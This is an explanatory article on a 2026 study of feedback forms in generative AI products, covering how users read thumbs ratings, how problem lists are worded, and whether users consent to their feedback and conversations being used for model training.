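The design of a feedback form affects what people report. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), academic researchers and eBay staff inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback about those features. Nearly all the others asked about bad results. Far fewer asked about good results, and some of those asked for less detail. The team then had 24 eBay employees evaluate 12 products and tested a new form with 13 eBay users.

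Users easily found the thumbs icons below a reply and used them for unhelpful answers. But some saw a thumb as a vote, so they searched the menus for another way to report harmful content or technical faults. A count of thumbs-down may therefore miss some of the most serious failures. When a feature produced both text and product listings, some users thought the thumbs referred only to the listings, while others thought they referred to the whole feature. A reward model trained on those clicks would treat the two opinions as the same label.

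Frik and colleagues recommend a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating followed by two optional steps: a short list of common problems and a comment box. They also recommend a separate way to report serious problems. The list works like a failure taxonomy written for users. It is quick to fill in and the answers are easy to count, but it covers only failures the company already knows about, so new ones have to come from the comments.

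The list of problems needs to be worded as carefully as a rubric item. Evaluators had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Users found "Not what I was looking for" too vague and preferred specific options such as "Left out important info". Most users didn't realise, or weren't sure, that they could pick more than one problem.

The study was limited to 13 eBay customers aged 36 to 70, who reported imagined problems that the researchers had assigned. The team also didn't train a model on their feedback, so there is no evidence yet that a better form leads to a better reward.

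### Consent to training on conversations

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may receive much more than the rating. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain how the company would use the feedback, who would see it, or whether the last prompt or the entire chat would be sent with it. If there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked, when some products had already sent the rating. Links to more information tended to lead to long, general policies that rarely mentioned feedback.

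Many of the 13 users expected the company to receive the exchange they were complaining about. Only two mentioned that the company might also collect data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. Most were not very worried about this, and some wanted the company to have their user ID so that it could follow up. One objected to sending a record of the session because the notice didn't say how far back the record would go.

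A person might let a company read a conversation to fix a fault but refuse to let it train a model on that conversation, especially if the chat concerns an illness or an employer's code. A feedback form needs to make clear, before the user clicks, which of these uses the click allows.

Withdrawing feedback is even harder. The form that Frik and colleagues tested gave users six seconds to unsend it, and several wanted longer. A company can delete a stored comment at any time, but that doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. With a cycle as short as Cursor's, a user who changes their mind the next day could already have contributed to four new versions of the model.
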